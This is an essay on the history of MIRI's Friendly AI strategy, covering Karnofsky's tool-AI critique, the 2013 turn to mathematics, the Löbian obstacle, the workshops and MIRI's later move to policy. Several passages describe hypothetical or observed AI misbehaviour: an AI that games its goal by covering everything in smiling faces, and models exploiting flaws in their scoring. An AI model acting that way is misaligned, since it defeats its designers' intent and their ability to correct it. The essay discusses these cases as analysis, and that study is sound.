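In most existing software, programmers can separate choosing an action from carrying it out, so Karnofsky saw no need to build an agent. He thought a tool-AGI might also help people work out how to make an agent safe, and make any earlier Friendliness theory obsolete. He complained that the institute assumed an AGI would be an agent.

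In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky argued that a tool AI's first step, calculating which action would maximize a parameter P, was already dangerous. No program can examine every possible action, so the one it finds depends on how it searches as well as on P. Computer scientists needed about thirty years to write a program that could solve any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. An AI that did better would have to be able to do original research and write its own code.

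Displaying the answer is difficult too. If the AI outputs a DNA sequence and says it will make a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check. The programmers could require plans that users understand, but the AI would then be choosing its output partly for its effect on their beliefs. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI tells him that he will certainly die soon. He then kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

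Yudkowsky concluded that a safe tool would need mostly the same specialists as a safe agent. He also disputed the idea that software naturally waits for approval, citing cars that adjust their own fuel mix and trading programs that place orders in microseconds.

His reply shows that removing the "carry out A" step isn't enough to make an AI safe, but it doesn't show that tools are as dangerous as agents. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky said he did not mean to deny completely that tools and agents differ in safety. A systems administrator wrote there that he routinely made programs that answered questions, then let them act once their answers were reliable. AI companies have since done something similar with chatbots. Karnofsky was right that useful AI could start as a tool, but starting that way gave people little reason to keep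 it a tool.

### Whether this was the organisation to do it

Karnofsky also doubted that the institute was competent enough for the job. It had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, about 22% of that year's budget of $541,080. It had few impressive endorsements, and it had passed up chances to test itself on anything with an objective measure of success. Its supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but he saw no achievements that showed they were. The staff appeared to spend most of their time on things other than AI or Friendliness theory. He thought donors would probably do more for the institute's mission by withholding their money.

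Muehlhauser read a draft and agreed with its criticism of the organisation's past competence. He had arrived as an intern in April 2011, with no management experience, and became executive director that November. He improved the organisation mostly by reading standard advice and asking people who had solved the same problems before. When he phoned the institute's advisors, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either.

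These admissions were unusually frank, and the new management was an improvement, but they don't fully resolve the complaint about how the staff spent their time. The writing on rationality had a purpose, as the 2003 call for programmers shows. Nine years later, though, the institute was still trying to recruit the specialists it needed.

### Smarter people first

Wei Dai had been arguing against the plan since 2004, when he suggested that the institute might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and studying ways to raise human intelligence. He later proposed, more specifically, that humanity invest in cloning or embryo selection, which he argued could greatly increase the number of people with exceptional ability. Humanity should also try to delay AI, in his view, until those children had grown up and could work on Friendliness.

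He did not claim the idea as his own. Vinge had discussed enhancing human intelligence in 1993, and Justin Shovelain circulated a document arguing for it around 2011. Shovelain told Wei Dai that most of the two dozen or so people who saw it more or less agreed. Wei Dai suspects that the idea went no further partly because Yudkowsky was determined to build Friendly AI directly, but says he has no direct evidence. Yudkowsky objected only mildly, writing that he was not strongly confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancing people, and that he might change jobs if a better technique appeared.

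Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a stronger objection in 2025. He thinks existing geniuses have done more to advance unsafe AI than safe AI. More geniuses would speed up both, so humanity would end up in the same place sooner. Selecting for good judgement as well as intelligence would help only if the science existed and parents used it that way.

The proposal therefore depends heavily on governments being able to hold AI back for a generation, which would give more able researchers time to work on safety. Otherwise, AI would probably arrive before the children were old enough to help.

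### "As necessary"

The bylaws MIRI adopted in early 2013 were a compromise between Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky. They gave MIRI the purpose of ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact. They listed research, raising awareness and giving advice first, and implementing such an intelligence "as necessary" last.

Muehlhauser explained the wording in a note to MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013). He hoped MIRI would never need to try to build AI itself, and he noted that few people gave a nonprofit much chance of building it first. But he feared that powerful people would ignore the problem until AI was only a few decades away, when there might be too little time to develop the mathematics. He wrote that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI itself creating Friendly AI, or "a functional equivalent". In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy*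 (2013), Muehlhauser also said that Yudkowsky's expectations about the future were concentrated on certain developments, while his own were more spread out.

The bylaws did not define when building the AI would become necessary, so both Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky could accept them. Muehlhauser considered building it a last resort, while Yudkowsky could read the bylaws as permission for what he already expected to do. MIRI's public strategy that April still called building a stably self-improving AI "one promising approach" to reducing the risk.

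Muehlhauser's essay also made a case for Friendly AI research that did not require MIRI to build anything. He argued that the long-term future matters enormously, that machine superintelligence will largely determine how it goes, and that Friendly AI research is the most promising way to influence the outcome. He considered the last claim the weakest. Even if it holds, the argument shows only that somebody should do the research.

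### The argument reopened in 2025

Wei Dai returned to the subject in late 2025. He argued that people knew enough by about 2013 to see that the plan to build a world-altering Friendly AI was a bad one, even if the technical problem had turned out to be easy. He made five charges:

1. MIRI was relying on its own novel and controversial ethical philosophy.
2. A small team could never be confident that it had found every hidden safety problem. If it was careful, it would never launch the AI, and the plan was pointless. If it launched anyway, the plan was reckless.
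3. Success would have given a small group enough power to change or destroy the world.
4. Most people would not have trusted MIRI with this if they had known about it.
5. The plan predictably inspired others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and made it harder for people calling for a pause to get attention.

Byrnes defended the plan, though he described his answer as about a quarter devil's advocacy. He thought the first four charges would apply to any project that built superintelligence. A large international project would also have an untested theory of ethics, safety problems it hadn't noticed, and leaders in a position to seize power. As he understood it, the case for MIRI's plan was that the plan was very bad but every other plan was worse. A critic therefore has to show that some alternative is better. Wei Dai had an alternative, which was to raise human intelligence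 and delay AI, so much of their disagreement is about whether delay was feasible.

On the second charge, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pointed out that MIRI had eventually stopped. When its later research failed, it changed course, much as Shulman had said a small team could. Wei Dai thought that if Yudkowsky's ideas had almost worked, MIRI might well have destroyed the world, so everyone was lucky that they fell so far short. MIRI's decision to stop is only weak evidence against this, because it is easier to give up research that is visibly failing than a design that looks finished.

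Habryka also questioned whether building an AI had ever been MIRI's main plan. Over about a decade of regular contact, he had understood its strategy as making technical progress, creating a research field and improving the judgement of important decision-makers. He objected when Wei Dai wrote that MIRI had meant to "take over the world", and Wei Dai changed the wording. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, recalled discussions there of using a limited AI for a drastic act, such as melting all the specialised chips used for AI. Habryka replied that recommending such an act to whoever builds powerful AI is very different from planning to do it oneself.

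Wei Dai and Habryka were partly talking about different periods. Wei Dai meant the years up to about 2013, and the video and Muehlhauser's note are good evidence that Yudkowsky expected MIRI or something like it to build the AI in that period. There is less evidence that he expected this in the years Habryka knew at first hand. Even in the earlier period, building the AI was a long-term intention that took up little of the staff's time.

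The fifth charge combines the effects of trying to build a Friendly AI with the effects of publicity. Shane Legg first encountered the idea of AGI at a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel. Byrnes argued that both count as publicity, since Yudkowsky could have given the talk and made the introduction without trying to build anything. The talk also came before the theory-first rule, when Yudkowsky still wanted to speed AI up. Byrnes guessed that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis had expected MIRI to fail and was not trying to beat it, and noted that DeepMind took a very different technical approach. Nobody in the discussion produced evidence that fear of MIRI had motivated a rival.

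The charge is more plausible against the publicity. Byrnes thought there was a strong initial case that the publicity had made AI arrive sooner, though it had also helped create the field of AI alignment, and he had mixed feelings about the result. Wei Dai had himself asked in 2004 for more publicity about the dangers.

The institute did not keep its aim of building a Friendly AI separate from its other work. It promoted rationality partly to recruit people who could build one. Without that aim, it might have had less reason to seek them out. Thiel had been donating to the institute for several years before DeepMind existed. Wei Dai looked for an explanation of why Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel and could not find one.

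## The 2013 turn to mathematics and how it fared

MIRI's new bylaws left open whether it would ever build an AI. The staff spent dozens of hours between January and March 2013 planning what to work on, took advice from more than twenty outsiders, and chose mathematics.

The institute had been doing research, training people in rationality and running the Singularity Summit. The training moved to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, and Singularity University took over the Summit with a little help from MIRI. The staff also cut most other outreach, because they doubted that more of it would achieve much and because the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and a new centre at Cambridge were starting to publicise the same subject with a prestige that MIRI could not match.

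The turn to mathematics was a large change in how the staff spent their time. As Muehlhauser wrote in MIRI's *2013 in Review*, most of the organisation's effort since 2006 had gone into outreach.

### Why mathematics

In its strategy for the year, MIRI sorted its research into three kinds. Expository research explains existing ideas to newcomers. Strategic research covers how technology will develop and what people can usefully do about it now. Friendly AI research covers how to build an AI that improves itself stably and has humane values.

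The strategy also divided Friendly AI research into math problems, such as the Löbian obstacle, and philosophy problems, such as how to extrapolate human values, which nobody could yet state precisely enough to treat as math. The staff hoped to turn all the philosophy problems into math problems eventually, as Claude Shannon had done for information and Andrey Kolmogorov for complexity.

MIRI expected Nick Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence to provide much of the exposition. It valued strategic research and kept Carl Shulman on it nearly full-time, but found it hard to buy more because few people knew enough to contribute. Newcomers could not easily catch up, since most of the existing analysis had never been written up clearly. MIRI had an advantage in Friendly AI theory because Yudkowsky had done more technical work on it than anyone else.

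Mathematics was also easier to share, because a mathematician could work on a precise problem without holding any view about AI risk. When MIRI posted a draft of its first result, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers commented within hours. Finally, MIRI expected research workshops to cost only about $5,000 each, and could use them to find out which problems and people were productive before hiring anyone.

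These are mostly reasons to think that MIRI could get mathematics done, not that the mathematics would make AI safer. The main link between the mathematics and safety is the hope of turning philosophy into mathematics. The examples given for that hope are all successes, but there are many old philosophical questions that nobody has managed to turn into mathematics.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action will achieve its goal. T might be arithmetic plus a description of the AI's surroundings. The AI is considering whether to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule with the same T. It can't predict everything a cleverer machine will do, so it has to reason in general terms:

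1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action achieves the goal.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does will achieve the goal.

The AI must carry out this argument inside T, so T has to prove step 2. This means T must prove □φ → φ for every sentence φ that the successor might rely on, where □φ stands for "T proves φ".

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and make a larger system by adding "φ is false" to T. The larger system proves that T does not prove φ. T fails to prove φ exactly when the larger system is consistent, so the larger system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent, so T proves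 φ.

If T proved □φ → φ for every sentence φ, including "0 = 1", it would prove that 0 = 1, and from that it would prove everything. An AI using such a system could "prove" that any action achieves its goal.

The AI can avoid this by giving its successor a weaker system. Let T₁ be arithmetic, let T₂ be T₁ plus the assumption that whatever T₁ proves is true, and build T₃ from T₂ in the same way. An AI using T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, where the sequence ends. An AI that starts with T₁₀₀ gets only 99 rewrites and loses some reasoning power with each, so this method is a poor basis for unlimited self-improvement.

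Another way to avoid the problem is to limit what the successor may do. The mathematician Nik Weaver, who visited one of MIRI's workshops, discussed this in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). If the successor only proves theorems and never acts, the original AI doesn't have to approve its future actions in advance. The drawback is that the original AI can rewrite only some of its own code.

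### What the workshops produced

The Singularity Institute held a trial workshop in November 2012, and MIRI held five more the following year.

| Workshop | Participants | Length | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | 4 | 1 week | Probability and self-reference |
| April 2013 | 12 | 3 weeks | As many open problems as possible |
| July 2013 | 8 | 1 week | Self-reflective agents |
| September 2013 | 11 | 1 week | Decision theory |
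| November 2013, Oxford | 11 | 1 week | Self-reflective agents |
| December 2013 | 13 | 1 week | Self-reflective agents |

The 2012 workshop's result concerned Alfred Tarski's theorem that a consistent and sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences. The usual reason is the liar sentence, "This sentence is false", which leads to a contradiction whether it is assumed true or false. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a "loophole" that Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had found by replacing truth with probability.

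In a system with access to its own probabilities, the sentence L, "The probability of L is less than one half", must have a probability of exactly one half. If the probability were lower, the system would assign a probability of one to that fact, and so to L. If it were higher, the system would assign L a probability of zero. Both are contradictions. The system avoids a contradiction at one half because it has access to its own probabilities only to within an arbitrarily small error, so it can't determine whether L's probability is below one half. The proof showed that such an assignment of probabilities exists but did not provide a way to compute it. MIRI (2013) told supporters that the result might lead to a solution of the Löbian obstacle.

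In June Yudkowsky and Herreshoff published a draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A tiling agent approves of successors like itself, so its design repeats like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways for a theorem-proving agent to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but they could not say what rule a self-modifying agent should follow if it reasons with probabilities.

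A careless way of avoiding the obstacle creates the opposite problem, which Yudkowsky described in a note the same year. An agent has to press a button at some point, and it doesn't matter when. Today it proves that tomorrow's version will press the button, so it waits. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, so the agent never presses it.

Löb's theorem also turned out to be useful. Patrick LaVictoire and others at the April workshop studied programs that play the prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's code. Suppose each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. A proof that both cooperate would then make both cooperate. This is □φ → φ, where φ is "both cooperate". By Löb's theorem there is such a proof, so they cooperate, even if their code is quite different.

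Muehlhauser estimated that MIRI published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in the previous twelve years combined, though he thought Yudkowsky's unpublished work from those twelve years far exceeded what was published. Academic interest was narrower than the Gowers episode had suggested. Of the 35 researchers who took part in 2013, 15 had doctorates, three were assistant professors or above, and nearly all were under thirty. They did less independent work on the subject afterwards than Muehlhauser had hoped. The leading researchers he approached often complained that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to be worth their effort.

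The workshops were more successful at recruiting. Nate Soares learned much of the necessary mathematics from a reading list on MIRI's website, attended a workshop in 2013, and was running the organisation two years later.

### The October conversation

The argument about MIRI's strategy continued after Karnofsky's 2012 critique. On 27 October 2013 he met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser again, along with Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. The transcript ran to 62 pages, and MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements.

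Yudkowsky argued that MIRI should gather people who could solve the problem, because civilization was not dealing with it and he did not expect it to start. He had little hope of taking a set of results to some unrelated AGI project thirty years later and making its AI safe. He thought the builders would have to care about safety from the start, far more than any existing project did.

Muehlhauser agreed that nobody else would do the technical work, but he also had other reasons for pursuing it, according to the transcript that Open Philanthropy hosts. He thought that by trying to design a Friendly AI, MIRI would learn things about strategy that it couldn't learn "from a philosopher's chair". Technical problems also attracted very able people, and he wanted those people to think about strategy too. He had already started a reading group on Bostrom's book for some workshop participants. These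 benefits did not depend on MIRI finishing the theory, so slow progress would weaken his case for mathematics less than Yudkowsky's.

Steinhardt doubted that AI developers had to design for safety from the beginning. He described a trade-off in which more technical work on safety lets developers add it later. Designing for it from the beginning takes the least technical work but the most persuasion, because someone has to convince the developers early.

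Amodei asked whether an AI would be unsafe if it contained a learned vision system, trained by Google, say, that was as good as the human visual cortex but that nobody fully understood. Yudkowsky said he would basically be happy to put one in a Friendly AI, because it would supply beliefs rather than make decisions. He worried more about opaque processes that chose the AI's actions, and most of all about ones that chose how it rewrote itself. He thought a designer who began with a safe architecture could use learned parts in many places, but he did not think anyone could add such an architecture afterwards to a large system built from those parts.

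He worried that tests would stop being informative. A thousand successful trials are good evidence about the next one if the conditions are the same, but superintelligence would change the conditions. In his example, an AI makes people happy in testing because pleasing them is its only way to get smiles. Once it is powerful enough, it covers everything in smiling faces. Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible. They argued that an AI needs a detailed model of people to please them at all, and that a system that brittle would fail long before it became powerful.

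Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between smiles and happiness perfectly well, but the programmers would have misunderstood the goal they gave it. An AI with false beliefs makes bad predictions and can notice when they fail, but "reality doesn't bite back" against a bad goal. Steinhardt expected an advanced AI to have a concept of what people really want, because that would help it predict them. But this would be one concept among perhaps a thousand, and designers would still have to connect it to the AI's actions.

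Later systems give each side some support. Language models learn much about what people want from predicting text, as Steinhardt expected. Developers have also trained models that understand a task but still exploit a flaw in its scoring, which is a small version of Yudkowsky's example. So far, developers have found these failures while they could still study and correct them. This doesn't settle whether Yudkowsky was right, because he worried about a failure that first appears when correction is no longer possible.

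The group also discussed whether MIRI had chosen the right problem. Yudkowsky said that the Löbian obstacle was "not a big obstacle to AI" and that the eventual theory might avoid it. He valued it because it was precise enough for other people to work on and gave them a way into how an AI should reason about itself. Steinhardt had heard him say this before and had taken him to mean that it was a minor obstacle. Steinhardt was much more excited about the question of how an AI, even one with unlimited computing power, could learn what to value. Yudkowsky agreed that there were other problems, but he had none as precisely defined.

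This was a drawback of choosing problems that outsiders could work on. One can defend that choice as a way to train researchers, which was part of the plan, but it weakens the claim that progress on the obstacle was progress towards a safe AI.

Karnofsky wanted Friendly AI to become an academic field like string theory, and thought MIRI should spend more time with AI researchers and less with whichever academics it could interest. Yudkowsky could not see how everyone could learn to build a Friendly AI without somebody having built an unsafe AGI five years earlier. Muehlhauser was already trying to interest academics, but he worried that developers could use published Friendly AI research to build AGI.

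### What became of the mathematics

The best-known result came in 2016, when Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published *Logical Induction*, which describes a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The probabilities act like market prices for contracts that pay $1 if a statement is true. The method sets prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

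A reasoner of this kind learns to trust its later self. Roughly, if it supposes that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 80%, then under that supposition it already gives the statement at least 80%. This is a probabilistic version of the trust that Löb's theorem rules out for proofs. But this trust applies only to beliefs, not actions, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

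Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, took up the case of actions. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities, though he did not show that such agents would tile. They sketch a proof for an agent that chooses its response to every possible observation in one calculation. If rewards depend only on what agents do, not on how they are built, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find the result unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision, so no earlier self has to trust a later one. They also prove a version with separate decisions, but only by assuming that those decisions never interfere with one another. They write that such theorems are a long way from giving practical advice.

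Logicians can still work on the original problem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when sentences can refer to themselves, and proposes two that remain consistent. For AI safety, though, the obstacle now seems to result partly from treating the AI as a theorem-prover. Hibbard made a similar complaint in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), noting that AI's recent successes had come from a shift away from logic and towards statistical learning. Yudkowsky was wrong about where AI was going. In the October conversation he said of neural networks, "They're still there but they lost, right?" Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around".

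By 2017 the research programme that had grown out of the 2013 mathematics was called "highly reliable agent design". Its goal was a complete, principled account of how an AI should reason and decide. That year the head of Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety work estimated a roughly 25% chance that it would apply to advanced AI. The estimated chance that it would significantly help people build safe AI was about 20% if the theory matured and they did little other safety research, and around 10% with other research taken into account.

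The assessor did not know of anyone using such a complete account to fix or design a real AI system, and few AI researchers supported the approach. The assessor was about 75% confident that training AI to reason from human examples and feedback was more promising, but still wanted the work to continue because hardly anyone else would do it, and thought MIRI was about the right size.

Soares replied that MIRI chose basic problems because solving them should help with many kinds of failure. He compared the research to Shannon's and Turing's, and said that an AGI could be worth running even if nobody had literally proved its code safe.

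AI companies later trained their chatbots with human examples and feedback, so the assessor was right about which approach would be usable. That doesn't show that the approach will keep a superintelligence safe. MIRI had also known that its own approach might not fit the first AGI. Muehlhauser said in October 2013 that the fastest route to AGI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower programs. Given Yudkowsky's doubts about making other people's AI safe, the mathematics could help in the way he intended only if an unusually careful project built AGI first. This was the fourth premise of the theory-first rule and the weakest part of the plan.

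### From research to policy

In 2017 MIRI began a separate line of research that involved more engineering and much less publication. Its researchers looked for new foundations for AI that people could understand and direct more easily than neural networks. In 2020 MIRI announced that this research had "largely failed".

That verdict covered the programme that began in 2017, not the mathematics of 2013, which Garrabrant, Demski and others had continued alongside it and which was still producing results. MIRI gave up the mathematics later, mainly because it thought too little time remained. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its priorities because it had concluded that technical research was very unlikely to succeed before someone built superintelligence. It parted with its remaining mathematical team in 2024.

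Some of the researchers have continued independently. A commenter on Demski's later research proposal, *Seeking Collaborators*, asked how much the Löbian obstacle matters if an AI's basic learning method stays fixed while the AI becomes very powerful. If safe AI of that kind is possible, designers could put off the hardest questions about self-modification.

As of late 2026, MIRI is calling for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. It has returned to the public outreach it cut in 2013, but its aim is now to get governments to stop AI projects, whereas before it was to recruit people for MIRI's own.

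Others still hope to reach safety through theory. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, founded in August 2026, wants to make advanced AI safe by design. Its researchers can check their ideas against highly capable AI systems, which nobody could do in 2013. But they probably have much less time than MIRI had, and they too will need developers to adopt any theory they produce.
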